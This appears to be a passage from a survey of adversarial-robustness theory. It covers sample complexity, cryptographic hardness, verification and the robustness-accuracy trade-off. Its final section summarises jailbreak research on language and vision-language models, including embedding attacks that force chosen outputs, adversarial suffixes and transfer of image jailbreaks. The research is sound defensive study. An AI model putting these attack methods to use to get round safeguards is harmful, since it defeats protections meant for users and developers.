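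### Why both results are true

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas under the 2026 theorems it requires no extra examples. The results differ because the 2026 bounds give the number of examples that is enough for the worst distribution, where ordinary learning already needs many. Linear classifiers on 3,072 inputs have a VC dimension of 3,072, so some distributions require thousands of examples even without an attacker.

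In the σ = 5 case of the Gaussian problem, one example was enough for clean accuracy and 20 were enough for robust accuracy, which is many times more but still far below the worst case. In general, requiring robustness can remove the advantage of an easy distribution, but it cannot raise the number of examples needed above the ordinary worst case by more than a constant factor.

Photographs are presumably an easy distribution in this sense, since networks with millions of parameters learn to classify them from 50,000 examples. The VC dimension of such networks is typically at least in the millions, so the worst-case bounds guarantee neither ordinary nor robust accuracy with so few examples. The theorems therefore don't establish how many photographs a robust classifier needs. The experiments with unlabelled images show that more data helps current methods, but a better learner might do as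 well with less.

### Would voting help in practice?

An obvious experiment is to train several networks adversarially, each on a random half of the training images, and combine their predictions by vote. The networks can train in parallel, unlike those in the 2019 boosting method. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether this would improve robust accuracy on new images or reduce robust overfitting, but they report no experiments.

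This approach may not work in practice. The proof assumes classifiers that are perfectly robust on their own training examples, but adversarial training only makes them robust to the attack it uses. Each network would also learn from half as many images, which matters if data are scarce. Most importantly, voting works only if the networks fail at different perturbations. Adversarial examples often transfer even between networks that share no training images, and no theorem guarantees that shared failures are rare for networks of realistic size.

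A majority vote changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD would stall. A fair test of the idea would have to attack the networks' combined scores or use attacks that need no gradients.

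## Computational hardness of finding a robust classifier

The voting learners of 2026 treat robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) as a single step, so Montasser's method is fast only if RERM is. For a neural network, nobody has an efficient method that is sure to carry out this step. Networks might therefore be vulnerable because the search for a robust one takes too long. To examine this idea, we need to separate four questions:

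- Does a robust classifier exist?
- Does a moderate number of examples determine one?
- Can an efficient algorithm find it from those examples?
- Can an efficient algorithm check that a given classifier is robust?

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proposed that the answer to the third question may be no even when the answers to the first two are yes. They took human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. They also proved that if the true task is one of N candidates, each with a robust classifier, RERM over those N classifiers needs only on the order of ln N examples, so 2^d candidates require about d examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri later showed that robustness raises the worst-case number of examples by at most a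 constant factor.

### Learning from averages

To show that a task is hard, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn restrict the learner to statistical queries. In each query, the learner requests the average, over all inputs and labels, of some function with values between 0 and 1. The answer may be wrong by up to τ, and the learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because each gradient is an average over examples. Most other standard methods also fit, but nearest-neighbour classification does not. About T/τ² examples are enough to simulate T queries.

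In their task, such averages cannot distinguish the two classes. Suppose inputs look like Gaussian noise except along one secret direction. In that direction, the first class takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. The second takes 0 with probability 2/3, and −1.73 and 1.73 with probability 1/6 each. Both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment of 0, like a standard Gaussian. Averages of coordinates, or of products of two or three coordinates, are therefore the same for both classes and don't reveal the secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can tell the classes apart even after a perturbation of length 0.36, because each value in one class is at least 0.73 from every value in the other.

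The full construction matches more moments, blurs the values slightly and hides several directions at once. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for the hidden directions, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of these choices.

So far even ordinary classification is hard. Adding one coordinate that is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second makes it easy. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to determine the label, but an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference. About d examples still determine a robust classifier, yet a statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise.

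The robust classifier in this task withstands perturbations of roughly constant length, while the inputs have length √d. The lower bound also doesn't rule out algorithms that aren't based on averages. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn think such an algorithm is unlikely to succeed here, because the only known problems where these algorithms succeed and average-based ones fail involve solving linear equations over finite fields.

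### A label that only a key holder can read

Cryptography gives hardness results that cover every efficient algorithm, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, describe a particularly simple construction:

1. Choose a secret key k, say of 128 bits. It selects a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns any string x into a single bit. To an efficient algorithm without the key, these bits look like coin tosses.
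2. For each example, draw a random string x. In class 0, attach the bit F_k(x). In class 1, attach the opposite bit.
3. Encode x and the attached bit with an error-correcting code, so that anyone can recover them even if an attacker changes up to an eighth of the encoded bits.
4. Put the label itself in front, as one unprotected bit.

An ordinary learner classifies every example correctly by reading the first bit. An attacker sets that bit to 0 in every example, changing at most one bit in each. The rest of the input still determines the class, but finding it requires computing F_k(x) and comparing it with the attached bit. The key holder can do this quickly, so their classifier is robust. Without the key, an efficient learner does no better than guessing on new inputs.

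More data would not help. Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so around 140 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

The construction requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier version that uses the factors of a large number as the key. Degwekar and colleagues point out that this version's efficient classifier can correct only a constant number of changed bits. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues also noted that a robust classifier could exist but take too long to evaluate. Replacing F_k with a function that nobody can compute efficiently produces a task where this happens.

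Degwekar and colleagues then proved a converse, that a one-way function can be built from any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. In such a task, the attacker's altered versions of the two classes must differ substantially, since a robust classifier can separate them, but no efficient learner can tell them apart. Cryptographers can build one-way functions from any such pair of distributions. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if photographs were a source of cryptography, and suggest that some undiscovered algorithm can efficiently find robust classifiers for natural tasks. Their proof assumes that a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so it doesn't apply if different learners fail against different attackers.

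### Linear and quadratic classifiers

These tasks were designed to be hard, so several groups asked whether the same difficulty arises for familiar classes of classifier. A robust linear classifier can be found efficiently, as long as a perfectly robust one exists. Its weights must satisfy y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁ for every training example to withstand an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, and linear programming finds such weights efficiently.

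In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) studied learners that must output a linear classifier when label noise prevents any from fitting the data perfectly. The learner's classifier may be slightly less robust and have slightly more error than the best linear classifier. Their algorithm repeatedly adds a random misclassified example to a small training set. If it never picks a noisy example, it finishes after at most M additions. They therefore run it a number of times exponential in M and keep the best result.

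If γ is the budget relative to the size of the inputs, M is of order 1/γ² for ℓ2 attacks and ln(d)/γ² for ℓ∞ attacks, so the running time grows roughly like 2^(1/γ²) for ℓ2 and d^(1/γ²) for ℓ∞. Ignoring constants, for γ = 0.25 and d = 3,072 these are about 65,000 and 6 × 10⁵⁵. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can be much faster in the ℓ∞ case, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, a logic problem described below. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) left open how fast improper learners could be.

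This result is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems, because finding the best linear classifier for noisy labels is intractable in general even without an attacker, and here the problem gets harder as the attacker's budget shrinks.

A quadratic classifier labels an input by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most two. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved that robust proper learning of these classifiers is NP-hard even when a perfectly robust one exists, although ordinary learning is computationally easy in that case.

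The difficulty lies in finding the attacker's best perturbation. Against a linear score, an attacker can choose the sign of each change separately. Suppose the score instead changes by −δ₁δ₂ − δ₂δ₃ − δ₁δ₃. To raise it, the attacker wants each pair of changes to have opposite signs, but three changes can't all differ in sign from one another. With thousands of such conflicts, finding the best set of changes is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues also gave an efficient learning algorithm, but it guarantees robustness only to perturbations smaller by a factor of order √(ln d). Ignoring constants, that factor is about 2.8 for d = 3,072.

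For Gaussian inputs, however, a November 2026 result suggests that requiring robustness can add little to the running time of learning. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers classifiers for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within r of the decision boundary. For a flat boundary, K is at most 0.8. The paper's algorithm outputs a classifier whose error is close to the lowest in this class, and only a share of order Kr of inputs lies within a chosen distance r of its boundary. If Kr is at most of the order of the allowed excess error η, the running time in d dimensions is about d^(K²/η²), up to logarithms in the exponent. This nearly matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning the same class without robustness.

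Earlier methods fitted a polynomial P(x), which could be accurate but fragile, and computing its largest value near x is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues avoid that computation by fitting a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a that stands for distance. They require

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a,

which means that Q rises at least as fast with a as it can with any movement of x. Increasing a from 0 to r therefore raises Q by at least as much as an attacker could by moving x a distance r, so Q(x, r) is an upper bound on everything the attacker can reach. In the same way, Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. The algorithm keeps the average gap between the two small. It enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the result.

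With K = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, so the method is not practical. But it shows that for Gaussian inputs, robustness adds little to the computation needed for learning. This conclusion does not apply to the hidden-direction task, whose inputs are deliberately not Gaussian, or to photographs, which are not Gaussian either.

### Checking whether a network is robust

After training a network, we still have to check whether it is robust. If we fix which ReLU units are active, the network is linear and linear programming can find the worst perturbation. But 30 units have about a billion on-off patterns. Katz and others proved that the general problem is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later repaired part of the proof.

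3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies m clauses such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns the clauses into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. If p, q and s are the values of a clause's three parts, where "not C" has the value 1 − C, the clause contributes

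⅔[max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, s − ½)] − max(0, (p + q + s)/3 − ⅓).

Each clause contributes 0 to the network's output if all three of its parts are false and ⅓ if at least one is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the true-or-false values they round to, so the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. If every input starts at ½, where the output is −m/6, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ½, then a method that could always decide whether the attacker can reach m/3 would also solve 3-SAT.

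Restricting the architecture helps little. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) for deep networks only four units wide. Soltanalian showed that, under a standard assumption, adding small random noise to all the weights does not make every such network easy to verify. Detecting backdoors can be harder than certifying robustness. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that searching for a hidden trigger pattern with finitely many possible values is one level above robustness certification in the usual hierarchy of complexity classes.

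*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that, in practice, exact verifiers can take exponential time, while faster ones rely on approximations and may fail to certify a robust network. All these hardness results concern the worst case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Hard verification also does not imply that robust networks are hard to find, because a learner can choose a network that is easy to check, such as one with a small Lipschitz constant and large margins.

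### Hardness as protection

Computational limits also apply to attackers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers can't find them. Each input x comes with a short digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a private key can produce. The classifier rejects inputs whose signature is invalid. An attacker who changes x must forge a new signature, which is possible with unlimited computation but not in any realistic time.

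The construction lets anyone generate examples by creating a new pair of keys for each one and including the public key in the input. An error-correcting code protects the public key, because an attacker could otherwise substitute their own. Another version requires the classifier to always give a label. In that version, efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time.

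Garg and colleagues also proved that such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers can exist only if some problems in NP are hard on average. There is no large gap when the parts of an input are independent, because efficient attacks are known for that case. Computational hardness does not currently protect ordinary image classifiers, since photographs carry no cryptographic signatures and a few gradient steps are enough to fool the network.

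Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied a setting where the attacker can submit any input, not only slightly changed ones, and the defender can flag suspicious inputs. They proved that every classification task learnable with sufficiently small circuits has at least one of the following: an attack of size about S that fools every defender of size below about √S without being flagged more often than natural inputs, or a defence of size about S that holds against every attacker of size below about √S. If S is a trillion operations, the side with less compute has fewer than about a million.

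The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few circuits. If the attacker wins, the attacker's mixture is a single attack that transfers to all the weaker defenders. The theorem doesn't establish which side wins for photographs. Gluch and colleagues also constructed a task with many valid answers per input. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender that does extra computation after receiving the input can achieve robustness on this task that no fixed model of limited size can.

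### Is image classification hard in this sense?

The cryptographic tasks prove that computational hardness can cause vulnerability, but they are very different from image recognition. In these tasks, once the attacker has erased the plain label, every efficient learner can only guess. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training keeps robust accuracy far above the 10% that guessing gives, even without extra images. This rules out such extreme hardness for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets, although closing the remaining gap could still be hard.

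Human vision suggests that a robust classifier exists and that a brain can evaluate it quickly, but it doesn't prove that an efficient algorithm could learn the same classifier from 50,000 labelled photographs. The key holder's classifier also exists and can be evaluated quickly, so these two properties don't guarantee efficient learning. People did not learn to see from such a dataset, and evolution may have supplied part of what they need.

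The failure of one training method is not evidence of hardness either. In the cluster model discussed earlier, changing the activation function was enough for gradient descent to find a robust classifier.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider whether learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. To prove that it is, researchers would need to agree on a mathematical model of photographs and show that an efficient robust learner for that model could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as breaking a cipher.

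An experiment could provide weaker evidence. Researchers could use a certifiably robust network to label a very large collection of images, then train new networks of the same architecture on the labeled images. This would ensure that a robust classifier that is quick to evaluate exists and that data is plentiful. If many different training methods matched the original network's clean accuracy but not its robust accuracy, and more computation barely helped, computational hardness would become a serious candidate explanation. A better algorithm might still succeed. If an algorithm efficiently learned to classify photographs as robustly as people do, it would refute the hardness hypothesis for that task.

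## Whether robustness costs accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2% on CIFAR-10, while networks adversarially trained at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 had 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. The paper suggests that this drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, and constructs a problem in which it provably is.

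### A problem where the two goals conflict

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. For d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only 52% of the time, but the average of all the weak features does 99.9% of the time.

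An attacker who may change each coordinate by 2η ≈ 0.11 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Suppose one has a clean accuracy of 99%:

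1. In 5% of natural inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label while the weak ones still come from the correct class. Call these mixed inputs.
2. The classifier is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs. Even if every error is on a mixed input, it gets at most a fifth of the mixed inputs wrong.
3. The attacker shifts the weak features of the other 95% of inputs. Each now looks exactly like a mixed input from the opposite class, so the classifier gives the opposite label at least four fifths of the time.
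4. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

In general, a clean error of δ limits robust accuracy to pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy by using only the strong feature. More data, a larger network or more computation cannot change this limit.

The weak features are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The conflict disappears if the strong feature always matches the label. The conflict also depends on the corrupted-instance definition, because an attacked input resembles the opposite class, and someone who knew the distribution perfectly would usually assign it to that class. The theorem applies to photographs only if they contain patterns that predict the label but that people ignore when they decide what a picture shows.

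### Boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under PGD, for a total of 54.2%.

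Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the label alternates every 0.1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.1. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move any input into an interval with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. In this example, too, the attack changes the true label.

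Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the largest change in the network's output within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. It doesn't involve the label y, so it also works on unlabelled images. The weight β sets the balance, as results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show:

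| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, the same increase in β raised accuracy under PGD from 91.1% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point. Both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart, so the split itself doesn't imply a trade-off.

### How far apart the classes are

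*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212, or 54 intensity steps. The usual attack budget is 8 steps per image, so an attacker who changes two images can bring them at most 16 steps closer. In MNIST, SVHN and a simplified version of ImageNet, images with different labels were also more than twice the usual budgets apart, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

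If the classes themselves are this far apart, a classifier that picks the closest class is perfectly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution are not separated this way, because the Gaussian features overlap and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

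Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best match between two distributions, gives a more precise limit. Bhagoji and others (2019) used it to find the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on two equally likely classes. The method pairs inputs from opposite classes whose allowed perturbations overlap. An attacker can move both members of a pair to the same point, where any classifier is wrong about one of them. If 100 cats and 100 dogs can form at most 30 such pairs, with no animal in more than one, at least 30 of the 200 answers must be wrong, a robust error of 15%. In the problem with strong and weak features, this method gives a minimum robust error of 5%, which the strong feature achieves.

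Yang and colleagues note that such bounds are zero for standard image datasets at the usual perturbation budgets. No pairs can form when images with different labels are more than twice the budget apart, so the zero bounds are not independent evidence.

Separation between the images in a dataset is also weak evidence that anyone can learn a robust classifier. In 50,000 images of static, each with a random label, even the closest two would typically differ by about 0.9 in some coordinate. A classifier could memorise them robustly, but it could not predict the label of a new one. The measurements show that the images in these datasets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but there might still be one on new photographs.

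Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, partly because the robustness these methods produce generalises poorly to test images. Schmidt and colleagues had also found this poor generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between performance on training and test images. When added to TRADES training on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and accuracy under PGD attack from 58.1% to 63.2%.

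### How limited data can create a cost

Robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists and all labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear regression without noise, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits its data.

Suppose the true output is the first of three coordinates, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 0), and a learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits its training data. From the single input (0, 0, 1), whose output is 0, it learns the weights (0, 0, 0). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the first coordinate has a mean square of 1 across the population, the second has a mean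 square of 11, and the two are uncorrelated, the mean squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 11)/4 = 3.

Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled inputs, and these can push a learner towards a solution that fits the rest of the population worse. With enough data, the learner would find the correct weights and the loss of accuracy would disappear. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found a different pattern, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples and began to reduce it as they added more.

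The remedy is Carmon and colleagues' self-training method, in which an ordinary model labels extra inputs used to train a robust one. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one and attacks do not increase its error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already reported that self-training mostly removes the trade-off in a simple curve-fitting problem.

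On CIFAR-10, extra data recovers only part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 87.3% to 91.8%, and their accuracy under PGD attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images.

The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their width, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%.

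### How the training loss can create a cost

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) traces part of the trade-off to the loss used in adversarial training. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 for a training image and 0.8 for another image within the perturbation budget. The loss pushes the network's output for the second image towards 0.6, although 0.8 is correct. A network that gave the true probabilities everywhere would therefore not minimise the loss, and training favours a network whose output changes too little between nearby images.

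Their alternative, SCORE, compares the network's output at each altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image, so a network that outputs the true probabilities is optimal. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. But if both losses use a proper distance between probabilities, SCORE differs from the usual loss by at most C, the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual loss helps until it reaches C. Reducing it further makes the network smoother than the true probabilities, which Pang and colleagues offer as a possible reason for robust overfitting.

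Replacing the usual measure of difference in TRADES with squared error, and choosing a fairly small β, raised one network's clean accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% when it was trained with a million generated images. Its robust accuracy stayed about the same, going from 60.7% to 61.0%.

The new definition can't account for the measured trade-off. Robust accuracy is calculated from predicted labels, not probabilities, so if no allowed change to the input alters the most likely label, the old and new definitions give the same robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

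Research on training methods continues to find that at least some of the accuracy loss is unnecessary for robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a change of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations applied to these images in training barely affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the remaining images made the network much less robust.

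### The cost in published models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks, including, for 184 of them, one with the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.28% |
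| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

These averages are rough estimates of the accuracy loss. Of the 184 matched baselines, 94 are for a related architecture because no published figure exists for the exact one. For example, the most robust ℓ2 model appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its baseline, which is a much smaller network. The baselines also come from different papers and model collections, with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest group used extra training data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. The averages also include weak models from as early as 2018, which has the opposite effect.

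The best models give a better idea of what is currently achievable. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to ℓ∞ attacks has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%. Another model, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes within 4.3 points of that result. Bunzel's robust accuracies are from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also records stronger attacks where it knows of them, which probably explains why it lists its top entry at 73.71% rather than Bunzel's 75.28%. When Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so these records had stood for about two years.

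### Attacks that change what people see

In 2024, Bartoldson and others studied how far larger models and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier record models had used computation inefficiently, and by balancing these factors better they trained a network with about 74% robust accuracy. But the formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would rise only slowly and level off near 90%.

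They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed an image so much that it no longer matched its original label. This contradicts the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class, at least for 32 × 32-pixel images.

It also limits what we can conclude from the separation measurements. Two photographs in the dataset may be 54 steps apart, but an altered photograph of a cat can look like a dog to people without coming close to any dog in the dataset. To score above the human ceiling, a classifier would have to label such a picture a cat, and might then misclassify natural photographs that look like it.

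The ceiling is an estimate for one network's attacks, not a mathematical limit. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found, with larger perturbation budgets, that perturbations made for robust networks influence people more than those made for ordinary ones. The ceiling may therefore depend on the network under attack. Even if it is accurate, label changes account for only about 10 of the roughly 25 percentage points between the best models and perfect robust accuracy. They don't explain the loss of clean accuracy, because a classifier that agreed with people on every altered image could still be right on every unaltered one.

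### Which trade-off is proved

Proofs that robustness must reduce accuracy cover only artificial distributions in which some inputs from different classes are close enough for an attacker to turn one into the other. Nobody has shown that photographs are like this at the usual perturbation sizes, except for the minority of images whose class an attack can visibly change.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy has been measured reliably in networks trained with current methods. Part of it comes from how the networks are trained, since changing the loss, the perturbations or the regularisation has recovered clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Limited data probably explain another part. If the remaining accuracy gap between ordinary and robust networks kept shrinking as both were trained on more relevant images, that would support this explanation. A gap that levelled off above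 zero, whatever the training method, would suggest that photographs contain useful patterns that a robust classifier has to ignore.

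## Whether these theories explain attacks on language models

The theories so far mostly concern image classifiers, whose inputs can change by tiny amounts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway.

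An attacker can replace a token with another but cannot change it by 3%. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the size of a replacement, so text has no natural perturbation budget. Some attacks reword a prompt, and others replace or add individual tokens. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes both from continuous attacks, which alter the embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model first converts its tokens into).

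The kind of failure also differs. Rewording a prompt may change the right answer, so the test is whether the response is acceptable for the new prompt, not whether it differs from the original response. This makes a jailbreak closest to an adversarial example under the error-region definition.

### How much of the output an attacker controls

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) proposed that networks are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has, as in image classification. In Fort's attacks on language models, the attacker changed the embeddings of the first *a* tokens to try to force the model to continue with a particular string of random tokens. Fort could vary the input and output dimensions by changing *a* and the length of the string.

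In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the longest string that attacks could force half the time was proportional to a:

t_max = κ·a.

In Pythia, a family of open models, κ was about 24 for the smallest model tested and over 100 for the two largest. In those two, changing the embedding of one token could therefore determine more than 100 tokens of output exactly.

Fort then compared the attacker's input with the output it controlled, measuring both in bits. In the smallest Pythia model, an embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from the vocabulary takes 15.6 bits. One embedding controlled 24.2 tokens, or 378 bits, so the attacker needed about 22 bits of input per bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the Pythia family. When Fort replaced tokens instead, forcing one output token took about 8 input tokens. Tokens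 were more effective per bit, but they are harder to exploit because each gives the attacker only 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 for an embedding.

Part of this result follows from counting. An attacker who can choose among N inputs can force at most N different outputs, so forcing longer outputs must require more control. Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, so the experiment doesn't test whether small changes are enough, nor does it test the linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. A jailbreak is also an easier goal than an exact string, since many different answers would count as success.

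### Training on perturbed embeddings

If theories about continuous inputs are relevant to text, training a model to withstand perturbed embeddings should also protect it against changes to its input tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) reported that this training made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more robust to three text attacks, and that the models remained useful for ordinary tasks.

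Replacing a token also changes an embedding, usually by a large amount. A model that withstood every embedding change of that size would also withstand the replacement. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee such robustness, and rewording a prompt changes many tokens at once. The result is evidence that the two weaknesses overlap, but it doesn't prove they are the same. *MixAT* improved robustness further by adding some token attacks to the training, so continuous training alone had left weaknesses.

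Fu and others (2025) studied attacks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a prompt. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), they found theoretical and practical evidence that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the suffix length used in training. Doubling the training length would then quadruple the length the model can withstand.

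### Models that also take images

Vision-language models accept images along with text, so the continuous theories apply directly to their image input. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) degraded three such models' descriptions of photographs by changing pixel values by at most 0.005, little more than one intensity step.

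One explanation links adversarial vulnerability to directions that a layer's weights nearly erase. Attacks tended to push the model's internal representations into these directions, even when they weren't designed to, and information about the image was lost. In the Lipschitz account, vulnerability comes instead from directions that the weights amplify. Of the three models tested, the one with the largest share of nearly erased directions was also the most vulnerable, but three is too few to establish a pattern.

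Image jailbreaks of vision-language models transfer unusually badly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models. They could always find an image that jailbroke the model they were attacking, but it had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once was about as easy as attacking one, but the resulting image still failed on models outside the group. It transferred strongly only when all eight were nearly identical to the target.

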